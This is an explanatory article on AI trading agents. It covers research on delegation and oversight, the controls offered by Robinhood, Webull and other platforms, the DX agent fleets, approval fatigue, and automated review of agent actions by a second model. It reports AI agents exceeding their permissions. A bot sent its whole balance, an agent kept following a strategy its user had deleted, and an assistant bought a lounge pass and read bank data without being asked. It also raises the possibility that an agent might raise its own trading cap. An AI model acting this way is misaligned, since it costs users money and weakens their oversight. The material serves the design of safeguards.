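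*Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2020) found that people were more likely to delegate investment decisions to an algorithm than to a finance professional, even one whose pay rose with the client's. In the experiment, 550 people from the Swedish general population made 25 investment decisions and could then replace them with those of an algorithm or a professional. People who made poorer decisions delegated more, as did those who tended to shift blame onto others. If the same holds for trading agents, the users who delegate the most will often be the least able to spot a bad order.

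The Swedish participants also tended to ask for more risk than they thought they had taken themselves. Professionals interpreted the same risk label very differently, so clients who had requested different levels of risk could end up with similar portfolios. There is no obvious reason why an instruction like "keep it fairly cautious" should be clearer to a language model.

In *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023) had 409 participants, mostly students in Pisa, trade three invented stocks three times a day for three weeks. Participants spent one week trading on their own and one with an algorithm, then chose how to trade in the third. Most chose to trade alone, though they were more willing to keep an algorithm if they could override it. The less biased traders were somewhat more likely to accept help, which is the opposite of the Swedish result. This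 might be because the Pisa participants had watched the algorithm trade for a week and the Swedish ones had not, but many other differences between the two experiments could also explain it.

One version of the Pisa algorithm only stopped people from trading. Even this reduced the bias towards selling winners, which is fairly direct support for the idea that taking the user out of the decision can help. In that market, a person who always sold after a rise and bought after a fall would be right 45% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who never traded.

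An adviser that only makes suggestions has less influence than these systems, because the user still has to act. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference. In spring 2024, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw one of two AI-recommended portfolios and could revise their own. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had produced the portfolios from the same table of products, but one portfolio was much more aggressive than the other.

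About 37% of the difference between the recommendations ended up in people's final portfolios. Four in five participants revised their choices, and those who did moved about halfway towards the advice on average. A short explanation of the advice had no detectable effect. The aggressive recommendation raised both expected return and risk, with no detectable change in expected return per unit of risk.

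These participants had chosen their own portfolios before the AI offered one, which seems to have limited its influence. A user who lets an agent trade without prompting her makes no such choice first. If she picks the model that favours aggressive portfolios, her account gets the whole difference between the models' portfolios instead of 37% of it. The experiment used two particular portfolios from older models, so it doesn't show which model she should choose. But it does show that the choice of model, which may take two seconds on a setup screen, can change how much risk she takes.

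Human investors who expect a stock to do well tend to buy only a little more of it, partly because acting takes effort. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found a much stronger link between forecasts and trades in AI agents, which shifted their portfolios aggressively towards assets they had forecast would do well, possibly because a model's forecast becomes part of the text from which it generates the trade. The user's mandate is also part of that text, so a careless phrase in it could have a similarly direct effect, although the experiment didn't test this.

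On the whole, each prediction is right about a different stage. Delegation can remove the mistakes people make from trade to trade, and it makes the goal, default and model they accept at the start matter more. The harm from a bad initial choice then depends on whether anyone notices it.

### Why people stop checking

Automation complacency makes users less likely to notice problems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it to what Bainbridge (1983) called the irony of automation. As a system takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, and so is poorly prepared to step in when the system fails.

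An investor who bought a stock herself usually remembers why. After an agent has traded for her for three months, she may not know what her account holds. If the agent then proposes a sale, she first has to work out why it bought the asset. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers, faced with a similar problem, treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. Their position paper draws on studies from other fields, such as programming, and doesn't measure investors. The mechanism is general enough that it probably applies to investors too, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

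Rare errors make checking feel pointless. Suppose one order in 200 is faulty and the agent proposes five orders a week. On average, the user will see about 200 sound orders over 40 weeks before the first faulty one. An agent that makes fewer errors gives her even less practice at recognising them, but she may still be better off overall because there are fewer to miss.

Checking also takes effort that may not be worthwhile. If one order in 200 is faulty and costs the user $20, checking all 200 at two minutes each takes almost seven hours and saves $20, or about $3 an hour. Robinhood's agentic accounts hold less than $2,000 on average, so sums of this size are realistic. A user who skips the checks may have better things to do, and a warning about complacency won't change that. But this calculation fails when faults come in groups. An agent that has misread the mandate will probably misread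 it again the next day, so catching the first bad order can save far more than $20.

Good recent returns are perhaps the most misleading reason for users to relax their oversight. In the Pisa experiment, whether people kept the algorithm depended mainly on how well they had done with and without it. Those results were a poor guide to its quality, because even the best possible strategy in that market was right only 54.8% of the time. If decisions are independent, an algorithm that good has about a one-in-seven chance of being right in fewer than 50 of 100 decisions. An algorithm that tosses a coin has almost a one-in-five chance of being right in at least 55. A user would need to see several hundred decisions to tell the two apart with any confidence.

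Real copy trading has a similar problem. Liu and co-authors, as summarised by Apesteguia and colleagues, found that copied trades on eToro were more likely to make money than other trades, but gained less when they succeeded and lost more when they failed. A user who sees a long run of small gains may stop checking shortly before a large loss. Users can also miss a clear breach of the mandate when it is profitable. If an agent buys options when its user wanted only shares, it has made the same error whether the options rise or fall, but the user is much more likely to investigate if they fall.

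Losses can make people intervene, but not necessarily well. The French savers were less likely to follow their robot's advice in the falling markets of late 2018 and early 2020. Keeping to a fixed target usually means buying shares after they have fallen, so savers who ignored the robot then were abandoning the plan when it was hardest to follow. All this evidence concerns whether people adopt or obey an algorithm. Returns probably also affect how carefully people read its orders, but the experiments did not measure that.

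### What the broker earns from an unchecked order

The broker designs the checks, and how it earns money affects which ones it wants. According to The Information, trading firms pay Robinhood for its customers' orders based on what they expect to earn from them, largely from the gap between buying and selling prices. Agents' orders could be worth less to these firms if AI systems react to news faster than people do, or more if their strategies are easy to predict, but it is probably too early for the firms to know.

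A broker earns nothing from an order that the user refuses. If a new approval screen led users to refuse one order in ten, the broker would lose roughly a tenth of its payments from those users, including payments for the faulty orders. Robinhood's executives have said they care more about attracting active traders and gaining market share than about revenue per trade, so agents that trade often can benefit the company even if it earns less on each order.

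When customers connect an outside agent, they or the AI company pay to run the model, so the broker gets the extra orders without that expense. Robinhood presumably pays each time a customer uses its free built-in agent, and having a second model review every order would add to its costs.

Robinhood also runs an automated investing service that charges a small percentage of the money it manages. By late April it had more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion in assets, over six times what agentic accounts held in the autumn. The fee grows with the customer's balance, so Robinhood earns nothing extra from needless trades and has one less reason to prefer an agent that trades a lot. Its interests can still conflict with the customer's, for instance when the customer would do better to withdraw money and pay off a debt.

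The Indian tool shows how the interests of broker and client can differ. Average trading fees rose by about 15% after clients used it. The increase came from clients who already held a diversified portfolio, and their returns did not improve. The clients who benefited most, those with only one or two stocks, did not pay significantly more. D'Acunto and colleagues describe the tool as a free perk, and these results don't show that the broker built it to raise fees. But if the broker had judged the tool by revenue, it would have seemed most successful with the diversified clients, whom it helped least.

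Copy-trading platforms add another party that can gain from more trading. ZuluTrade paid copied traders a commission on their followers' trading volume, so copied traders earned more by trading more. A company that supplies trading agents would have the same incentive if a broker paid it per order.

Brokers have reasons to add checks. Faulty orders lead to complaints, take up support staff's time and attract regulators, and customers who lose their money stop trading. Robinhood turned approval prompts on by default in its built-in agents, which a company interested only in the number of orders probably wouldn't have done. But the commercially easiest safeguards are those that don't reduce the number of orders, such as a notification after each trade. Brokers have less reason to promote limits that stop an agent before it trades, or to make those limits strict by default.

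## Setting the agent's limits before it trades

Users who don't want to check every order can restrict what an agent can do. They can limit the money in its account, the size and number of its orders, the assets it may buy and how much it may borrow. They can also set a loss at which it has to stop, or let it read market data without trading. Few platforms offer all of these controls. Almost any agent accepts instructions in words, which are the easiest limits to set, but the agent can break them more easily than the other limits.

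A cryptocurrency bot called Lobstar Wilde, which wasn't connected to a brokerage account, broke such an instruction in February 2026. According to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026), an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". When it tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X, it sent everything it held, which was about $250,000 according to the bot. A cap of $100 per transfer would have blocked the transfer, whatever caused the mistake. If that figure is right, the initial $50,000 didn't limit the possible loss, because the bot's holdings had grown fivefold. Similarly, the agent in an agentic account can lose any profits that the user leaves there.

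### What five platforms let users set

Robinhood and Webull describe their controls on their own pages. Finder's August review of company disclosures covers Public, SoFi and Coinbase, but it is a summary and may omit some of their settings.

| Platform | Money the agent can use | Limits on orders and assets | Checks before trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | A separate agentic account | Stocks, crypto and single-leg options only; no cap on order size or number listed | Approval of each trade, on by default for in-app agents |
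| Webull, server run by Webull | Any accounts the user selects, including margin, retirement and futures accounts | No cap on order size or number listed | Confirmation of every order in Webull's own app |
| Webull, server the user installs | The user's Webull accounts | Caps on the value and quantity of each order; optional list of permitted symbols | Optional read-only setting |
| Public | The user's Public brokerage account | None listed | Approval of each agent before it starts |
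| SoFi (Composer) | Not described | Trading rules that the user sets in advance | Optional test of the rules on past prices |
| Coinbase for Agents | A separate sub-account with a capital limit | Cap on trade size; choice of permitted assets | Not described |

Coinbase appears to offer customers the most complete set of limits. None of these descriptions mentions a cap on the number of orders or a loss at which the agent must stop. Robinhood says its agents trade "within the strategy and limits you set", but once a customer turns approvals off, the only dollar limit its pages describe is the account balance.

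Webull's hosted server relies on the user instead. The agent can only draft orders, which the user has to confirm in Webull's app. But she can give the agent access to the account holding her retirement savings, so she has to limit the money at stake herself by choosing a small account. Webull also classes some risky actions as "non-trading". For example, an agent can publish posts and comments in Webull's online community under the user's name, and the tool list has no mention of a confirmation step for this.

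The server that users install themselves has real caps. Its PyPI listing, which covers the US, mentions limits on order value and quantity and a list of permitted symbols. Webull's documentation for Singapore gives default limits for US stocks of $10,000 and 1,000 units per order, with no restriction on symbols. The average agentic account at Robinhood holds under $2,000, and a $10,000 cap would never stop an order in an account that size. Many users would probably keep the default, since fewer than 5% of the Indian robo-adviser's clients changed its default goal.

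Another weakness of these caps is that they are settings on the user's own computer, where coding agents can edit files. An agent could raise its own cap, perhaps while trying to fix an error message about a rejected order. A cap on the broker's servers doesn't have this problem.

Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* recommends starting in read-only mode if the platform has one. For a few weeks, the user can ask the agent what it would buy and count how many of its proposals break the limits she plans to set. She learns more from this trial about whether the agent follows the mandate than about whether it makes money.

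### Limits on losses and limits on trading

Suppose a user puts $5,000 into an agentic account, caps each order at $500 and allows ten orders a day. The agent can then trade $5,000 worth of stock daily. Even without a commission, trading costs money because buyers pay slightly more for a stock than sellers receive. If this costs 0.1% of each trade's value, an agent trading the maximum would spend $5 a day without breaking either cap. Over the 252 trading days in a year, that adds up to $1,260, about a quarter of the account.

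A loss limit wouldn't catch this. A rule that stopped the agent after it lost 5% in a day would take effect at $250, fifty times the daily cost. A cap on turnover, the total value traded over some period, would work better. With a cap of $5,000 a month, the same trading costs could not exceed $60 a year.

The caps in this example also do little to limit the loss from a bad choice of stock. The agent can put all $5,000 into one company within a day by placing ten orders, and if the stock falls by 40%, the user loses $2,000. Limiting any one stock to a fifth of the account would reduce that loss to $400, though the agent could still buy five chipmakers that all fall together. A lower cap on daily orders would give the user more time to step in. If she allowed two orders a day instead of ten, the agent would need a full trading week to invest everything, and she might notice the problem on the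 second day.

The account balance limits the user's loss only if the agent's trades can't leave the user owing money. Margin loans, futures and some options can lose more than the user put in. Webull warns about this for margin and options, and its hosted server can give an agent access to margin and futures accounts. Robinhood gives a similar warning about complex options strategies, including those with several legs. According to Finder, Robinhood's agents can't place multi-leg trades.

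Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a set of terms for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, covers agentic accounts opened with margin. It also allowed testers to schedule automated tasks as often as every minute. Customers may have different terms, but the two features would be dangerous together. A task that runs every minute would run 390 times in a regular trading day, so buying or selling $20 of stock each time would add up to $7,800 in trades a day.

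### How settings affected two fleets of agents

The most detailed record of how settings affect running agents comes from the laboratory DX Research Group. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) analysed two systems that the group had built, so they had an interest in finding that the design of such systems matters. But they report that both fleets did badly, and they list three of their own earlier findings that they have withdrawn.

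The first system, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users funded 3,505 accounts, called vaults, with real cryptocurrency, and an agent controlled each one. The agents all used the same Qwen model. About every five minutes, each agent bought, sold or waited, choosing among 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that usually start as internet jokes. Every swap cost 2.3%, so swapping the whole balance 30 times would halve it even if prices never moved. Only 16% of vaults finished with a profit, and the median vault lost about half its value.

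The second system, DXAP, had 500 to 599 agents over its first ten weeks, from June to August 2026, with roughly a hundred active at a time. Most started with $10,000 in play money and traded at live prices. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price without expiring and let a trader use leverage. At five times leverage, $100 controls a $500 position, so a 2% price fall costs $10. The exchange liquidates, or closes, a position if losses use up nearly all the money behind it.

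DXAP's agents also lost money. At a uniform fee rate they were down $217,000 by late July, and without fees they would have been down $148,000. Fees made up about a third of the loss, so a cap on turnover alone would not have made the fleet profitable.

Users of both systems had the same five sliders, each running from 1 to 5. These controlled how often the agent traded, how much risk it took, how large its trades were, how long it held them and how widely it diversified. Users could also write a strategy in words.

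In DXAP, each step up on the risk slider came with about 0.4 more leverage, which adds $1.70 of exposure per dollar behind a position between the lowest and highest settings. When users named a leverage in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely. The slider may not account for the whole difference, because users chose their own settings and those who chose 5 may also have written bolder strategies.

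The agents didn't adjust their leverage to volatility. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had fluctuated over the previous 24 hours, and the median leverage was five in every group. A typical hourly price move would change the money behind a position by about 1.5% in the calmest group and almost 9% in the most volatile, and the share of positions that ended in liquidation rose from 0.7% to 4.3% between those groups. The risk a user accepts by capping leverage at five therefore depends heavily on what the agent buys. Barton and colleagues recommend that the software handling the orders reduce leverage when volatility rises, instead of leaving this to the agent's instructions.

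Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of all money lost on losing positions. Of these liquidations, 128 (62%) came from agents that followed a momentum strategy, which means buying what has recently risen, and had the frequency slider at its maximum. These agents held about 11% of all positions, so roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of other agents' positions. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had 411 positions and no liquidations.

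Momentum alone looked safe, so a setup screen that checks each setting separately would miss the risk of combining it with the highest frequency. A useful warning would have to appear when a user picks both. Nobody assigned these settings at random, though, and the people who combined them may have wanted to gamble. The play-money system also closed losing positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have, so agents trading real money with the same settings would probably face more liquidations.

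DX Research Group also tried to make the agents more careful through their prompts, which required them to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation each time they opened a position. The agents complied in 45% of cases, but their positions stayed the same size. Positions for which they stated the distance were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Barton and colleagues think this is because agents tended to state the distance when they were already trading aggressively, so the statement itself probably did no harm. But a user who tells her agent to "consider the risks before every trade" might get a paragraph about risk and the same order the agent would have placed without it.

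### Lists and crowds

Robinhood's Top Movers list led people to buy the stocks on it, and a similar list had a similar effect on DXAP's agents. Before each decision, the agents received text listing the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded contracts, out of about a hundred. The listed contracts made up 46.5% of the positions they opened, compared with about 9% if they had picked at random.

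The agents might have sought out big price moves even without the list, so Barton and colleagues compared the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, with the fourth-biggest, which wasn't. The agents chose the third 1.75 times as often, although market conditions for the two were statistically indistinguishable. This comparison uses the same logic as the $300 million cutoff in the study of Robinhood's list, and it is the strongest causal evidence in the DX record.

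Users did not choose the length of the list and had no slider for it. The same may be true of a broker's customers, who see their own settings but not everything the agent reads. Webull's hosted server, for example, offers agents tools that return the top gainers and losers, the most actively traded stocks and the stocks most popular in its community. A Webull agent has to request these lists, whereas DXAP's agents received theirs every time, so the effect could be weaker. A user can protect herself by limiting the agent to a list of permitted symbols. If it may buy only five index funds, a list of the day's biggest gainers can't lead it to buy anything else.

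Agents that read the same information can also end up buying the same thing. On 1 March, 1,544 of DX Terminal Pro's 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour, with 441 purchases in the busiest minute. In an average hour, the whole fleet made about 600 trades across all tokens. Of the 908 vaults that bought FEET on its launch day, 82 still held it at a later count, and 89% of those were losing money on it. That loss rate doesn't cover the other 826 vaults, which had already sold.

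The agents shared a model, a short list of tokens and a five-minute cycle, any of which could have contributed to the rush. Over the three weeks, the average overlap between two vaults' holdings, measured as the share of their combined tokens that both held, also rose from 30% to 47%. But the system periodically eliminated the weakest token, which would increase the overlap even if the agents didn't respond to each other's purchases.

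In June 2026, eight members of the US Congress wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, worried that agents trained on similar data would trade alike and make markets more volatile. Finder calls this concern speculative and untested at scale. The FEET episode shows that such herding can happen in a small market where every agent runs on one model.

Some evidence also suggests that agents with the same model won't always trade together. In a separate test, DX Research Group gave several models each market situation three times, without the option to do nothing. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. With this much variation, a rush like the one into FEET probably happens only when one option clearly stands out. Robinhood's customers can choose among several models, which should spread their trades further unless most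 of them pick the free one.

Caps on individual accounts don't prevent herding, because 1,500 small orders can still move the price of a small asset. The user can at least keep her own agent out of markets where this is likely. When Robinhood users rushed into a stock, later losses appeared only in companies worth less than $1 billion, so restricting the agent to large companies would be a reasonable precaution.

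### When settings and instructions conflict

A user may set the frequency slider to 1 but then write "jump on every opportunity". DX's two systems resolved such conflicts in opposite ways.

In DX Terminal Pro, the sliders took priority over the written strategy. Agents with the lowest activity setting and an insistent written strategy traded on 3.95% of their turns, compared with 1.51% for all agents on that setting. Barton and colleagues describe the higher rate as elevated but still bounded by the slider. But at one turn every five minutes, it amounts to about 11 trades a day, compared with about 4 for the setting overall. Many people who choose the lowest of five settings would be surprised by even four trades a day. In DXAP, the written strategy often took priority over the frequency slider, and agents traded far more often than their users had set.

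Either order of priority can be sensible, but the user has to know which one applies. She would learn more from a label such as "at most two trades a day" than from a slider position. The app could also flag a conflict when she saves the mandate and prompt her to confirm which instruction she meant.

Barton and colleagues argue that structured controls work better than conversation. In DX Terminal Pro, 41% of the 87 owners who used only the sliders and never the chat made a profit, the highest share of any group. Owners who wrote concrete instructions with numbers were profitable 4.2 times as often as "the median", but it is unclear what "the median" refers to. It can't be the 16% of all vaults that made a profit, since 4.2 times that would be 68%, well above the 41% reported as the highest share.

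Both results are correlations. Owners who never used the chat may have left their agents alone and paid fewer of the 2.3% fees, and people who write numeric instructions may know more about trading. The first group had only 87 owners, so its profit rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. These figures are a reason to test numeric controls, but they don't show that a chat user would have earned more by switching to sliders.

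### How much to leave to the agent

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) provides better evidence on written rules because some of its tests changed one rule at a time. Its benchmark simulates three periods in the US stock market: the rise of 2026 up to November, the long fall of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Every fifth trading day, an agent receives prices and recent headlines for 56 large companies and decides what to buy and sell. Wang did 91 runs in total, using six models from four companies.

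No run earned a statistically significant alpha. A single year is too short to detect a modest edge, but the average across all runs was -2.3% a year. The agents' individual trades did about as well as random picks from the same industry.

A simple trend-following rule, which buys and sells when short-term and long-term average prices cross, earned 19% in 2026 and 67% in 2020. The best model averaged 8% and 25%. However, the trend rule was only one of five simple rules that Wang tested. In 2026, the other four each earned less than 5%, and four of the six models did better. In 2022, the trend rule lost 5.9%, and five of the six models did better. A user would have needed to know in advance which rule to pick. The tested models include GPT-5.6 Luna, from the line that Robinhood offers free, but they were all small or mid-sized, and stronger models might do better.

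The agents were particularly bad at deciding how much to invest. In 2020, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Wang concludes that users and developers should set limits on cash and exposure themselves.

His agents did follow such limits when the prompt contained them. Wang compared runs of GPT-5.6 Luna with and without a rule to keep at least 30% in cash whenever the market looked uncertain or risky. The rule reduced the share of money in stocks by 30 percentage points on average and the largest fall from a peak by 9 points, with no measurable effect on returns. A rule to keep half the money in cash at all times reduced the largest fall by 18 points. Compared with the same agent without the rule, it raised returns by 24 points in the falling market of 2022 but lowered them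 by 25 points in 2020. Capping each stock at 25% of the account had no clear effect on the largest fall. For someone who mainly wants to avoid a large loss, the amount of cash is therefore probably the first limit to set.

Wang's agents also chose not to borrow, although their prompt allowed positions worth up to twice the account. In DXAP, by contrast, the typical position used five times leverage. DXAP's agents traded futures, which have leverage built in, and their users had a slider for risk, so an agent's caution in one app may not carry over to another.

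Written rules may have worked well in this benchmark partly because the conditions were easy. The agent made one decision a week from a fresh prompt, without tools or a long memory. DXAP's agents ran continuously and kept notes. One user deleted her agent's strategy and had good reason to think the change had taken effect, but the agent then opened 31 of its 32 positions under the old strategy and was still citing the deleted text three weeks later.

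### Limits that the agent can't ignore

Before accepting an order, the broker can check it against any limit that is a number or a list, such as limits on order size, the number of orders, turnover, permitted assets, leverage and the share of the account in one stock. The check works the same way whether the model has misread the mandate, used an outdated one or followed a malicious instruction in a news article. It has to run on the broker's servers, and the agent must have no tool that changes it. The broker should also check for a minimum amount of cash, even though Wang's agents kept to theirs.

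There is no simple way to check whether an order follows an instruction like "keep it fairly cautious" or "avoid hype". An app could suggest specific limits based on the instruction, such as 50% cash and no options, and ask the user to confirm them. These limits would then reduce the damage if the agent misunderstands the rest of the instruction.

Loss limits are harder to enforce because the price can jump past the limit before the order can sell. A stop-loss order sells once the price drops to a set level, but if a stock closes at $50 and opens the next morning at $40, an order to sell at $48 will get about $40. Stop-losses can still help a good deal. Barton and colleagues estimate that automatically closing each DXAP position after a 2% fall or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by about 0.4 percentage points per position, with more than half of the improvement coming from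 avoided liquidations. The fleet would probably still have lost money, since none of the 16 exit rules they tested was clearly profitable.

The protection also has to take effect at the same time as the purchase. DXAP's agents first opened a position and then set the order that would close it. During one 48-hour period, an error blocked the second step for 24 of 35 new positions. Barton and colleagues recommend combining the two steps into a single order, so that the system doesn't open a position if it can't place the stop-loss.

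## Choosing which orders need the user's approval

An order can satisfy every limit the user sets and still be one she wouldn't want. If she caps orders at $500 and permits only large US companies, the agent can still misread a headline and buy $480 of an airline's stock. To catch that order, a person or a program has to review it before the broker accepts it.

An app can ask the user to approve every order, or only orders with certain features. It can also pass each order to a second AI model, which blocks it or lets it through. Another option is to let the user set standing rules, such as "allow index funds, never buy options, ask me about everything else".

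Agents outside finance often make users choose between frequent approval prompts and review by a model that they can hardly inspect or adjust. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reports this from tests of five products from OpenAI and Anthropic. Approval rules should be easier to write for trading, because an order has only a few fields. But Robinhood describes its approval setting as a single switch for every trade, so a customer can't turn off approval for $20 purchases without also turning it off for $2,000 ones.

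The agent must not be able to skip the prompt for any order the user has chosen to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 38 of them the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the software dropped the instruction from the model's working text when it shortened a long conversation. An "always ask me first" instruction typed into a trading agent's chat could be lost the same way. The broker's server should therefore hold each order that needs approval until the user responds.

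### Who will change the default

Robinhood shows customers the approval setting when they set up an agent built into its app. Approvals are on by default, and customers can change the setting at any time. In May 2026 the company had chosen the opposite default for its Agentic Credit Card, a virtual card that an agent can use for shopping. The agent could buy without asking unless the customer opted in to approving each purchase. The card had a spending limit that only the customer could change, which partly justifies the looser default.

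People tend to keep defaults, either because changing them takes effort or because they read the default as a recommendation. Nearly all the Indian robo-adviser's clients, for example, kept its default goal. This tendency suggests that most users of the in-app agents would keep approving trades and few cardholders would start approving purchases.

Unlike a default goal, however, an approval default keeps interrupting the user. Each prompt takes a few seconds and reminds her that the setting exists, but once she turns approvals off, nothing reminds her to turn them back on. The closest evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked for approval by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over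 40%. Some of this difference may be because people who trusted the agent from the start used it more. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that 62% of users had at some point bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

Customers whose agents rarely trade will therefore probably keep Robinhood's default the longest. Suppose 90 out of 100 customers keep approvals on and their agents each place one order a week, while the other ten switch approvals off and their agents each place 50. The broker could truthfully report that 90% of customers approve every trade, although about 85% of orders would go through without approval.

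Companies can change defaults too. In August Anthropic made review by a model the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Users who had chosen a different default kept it, though some got a prompt to switch. If a broker did something similar, a customer who had accepted the default approval setting without actively choosing it could lose it without deciding to. The broker could prevent this by asking her to choose during setup and recording the answer as her own choice.

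### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

Standing rules should let a user answer a question once instead of every day. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US residents who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of tasks, such as sorting out a calendar and arranging a trip to the airport. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, which Yan calls overreach. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read the user's bank transactions.

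One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For another group, an AI model let eight required actions through and sent the other ten to the participant. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. These rules applied all day, and five required actions that fitted none of the four kinds went ahead without a prompt.

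The standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action, with a margin of error of about 12 points. In the raw figures, 40% of overreach got through when participants approved every action, 60% with standing rules, and 46% with the AI model. The difference between the AI model and standing rules was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions remained high in all three groups. The rules did not clearly save time, since setting them up took most of the time participants saved by seeing fewer prompts.

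The rules were weak mainly because most of them put off the decision until the agent asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. None of the day's tasks required reading private information, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked any of them, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known in advance that the tasks wouldn't require it, and "ask" must have seemed like the careful answer.

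It is less clear why participants with standing rules then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among those asked to approve every action. Part of the gap probably arises because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, and they were perhaps the most likely to refuse. This can't explain the whole gap, because the approval rate is still 54% if every action that the rules handled automatically is counted as a refusal. Setting the rules may have made participants feel that they had already done the careful part, but the study didn't test that. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the group that saw the most prompts approved the least.

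No real money or data was at stake, and some of the overreach may have been welcome, since almost everyone agreed to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, participants with standing rules still approved 61% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 32% among participants who were asked to approve every action. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the participants recruited at the start.

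All three groups felt about equally in control, so a broker can't judge its approval rules by asking customers how safe they feel. Yan suggests that before people save an "ask" rule, an interface could show them how often the rule would require their approval. A broker could estimate this from the agent's proposals during a read-only trial. A user who learns that her rules would have interrupted her 31 times in two weeks might change a few to "allow" or "never".

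### How approval wears out

Most evidence on approval fatigue comes from programmers, whose coding agents can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026, they accepted 97%. This doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably fine. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Plans come up less often, and each describes a whole approach, which may be easier to judge than a single command. Users may also reject a sound plan because they want something different.

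Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused the command, and the other 86% approved it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline looks like fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. The 17% is more troubling, because even fairly fresh reviewers missed five out of six dangerous commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own savings might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace the prompts with its own automated review.

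Yan's participants did far better, refusing about 60% of overreach when every action needed their approval. Their prompts described actions in everyday language, and seven of the 18 involved overreach, whereas each tester saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. A trading agent's orders are probably closer to Yan's actions in how easy they are to understand, especially with a good approval screen, but closer to the testers' commands in how rarely something is wrong.

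Programmers say they check some permission requests more carefully than others. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permission requests, 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% said they approved by default. But 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. People may well overstate their own care, but these answers are a reason to save approval prompts for orders that are unusual or have serious consequences.

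If prompts are too annoying, people may turn them off. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports and counted problems with user review among the causes of 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. The reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people don't report the sessions in which it worked.

Users who stop approving each action may still supervise in other ways. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. But only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Others happened because the agent was slow or the user already had what she needed. Stepping in late also works better with code, where a programmer can often restore a file,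 than with an order the exchange has already filled.

### Letting another model review the orders

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second model that reviews the agent's riskier actions. According to Anthropic, actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project. For the rest, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The reviewing model first makes a quick judgment that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length about anything it flagged. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

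Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study. In an earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 10% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. This is worrying for trading, where the main question is often whether the user consented. Wiping a company's database looks dangerous, but a $480 purchase of airline shares may be exactly what one user wants and a clear mistake for another. The reviewing model would have to interpret the same "keep it fairly cautious" instruction that the agent may have misread, and two copies of one model could easily misread it in the same way. Anthropic tested auto mode on coding,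 so its results don't show how many faulty orders such a reviewer would catch.

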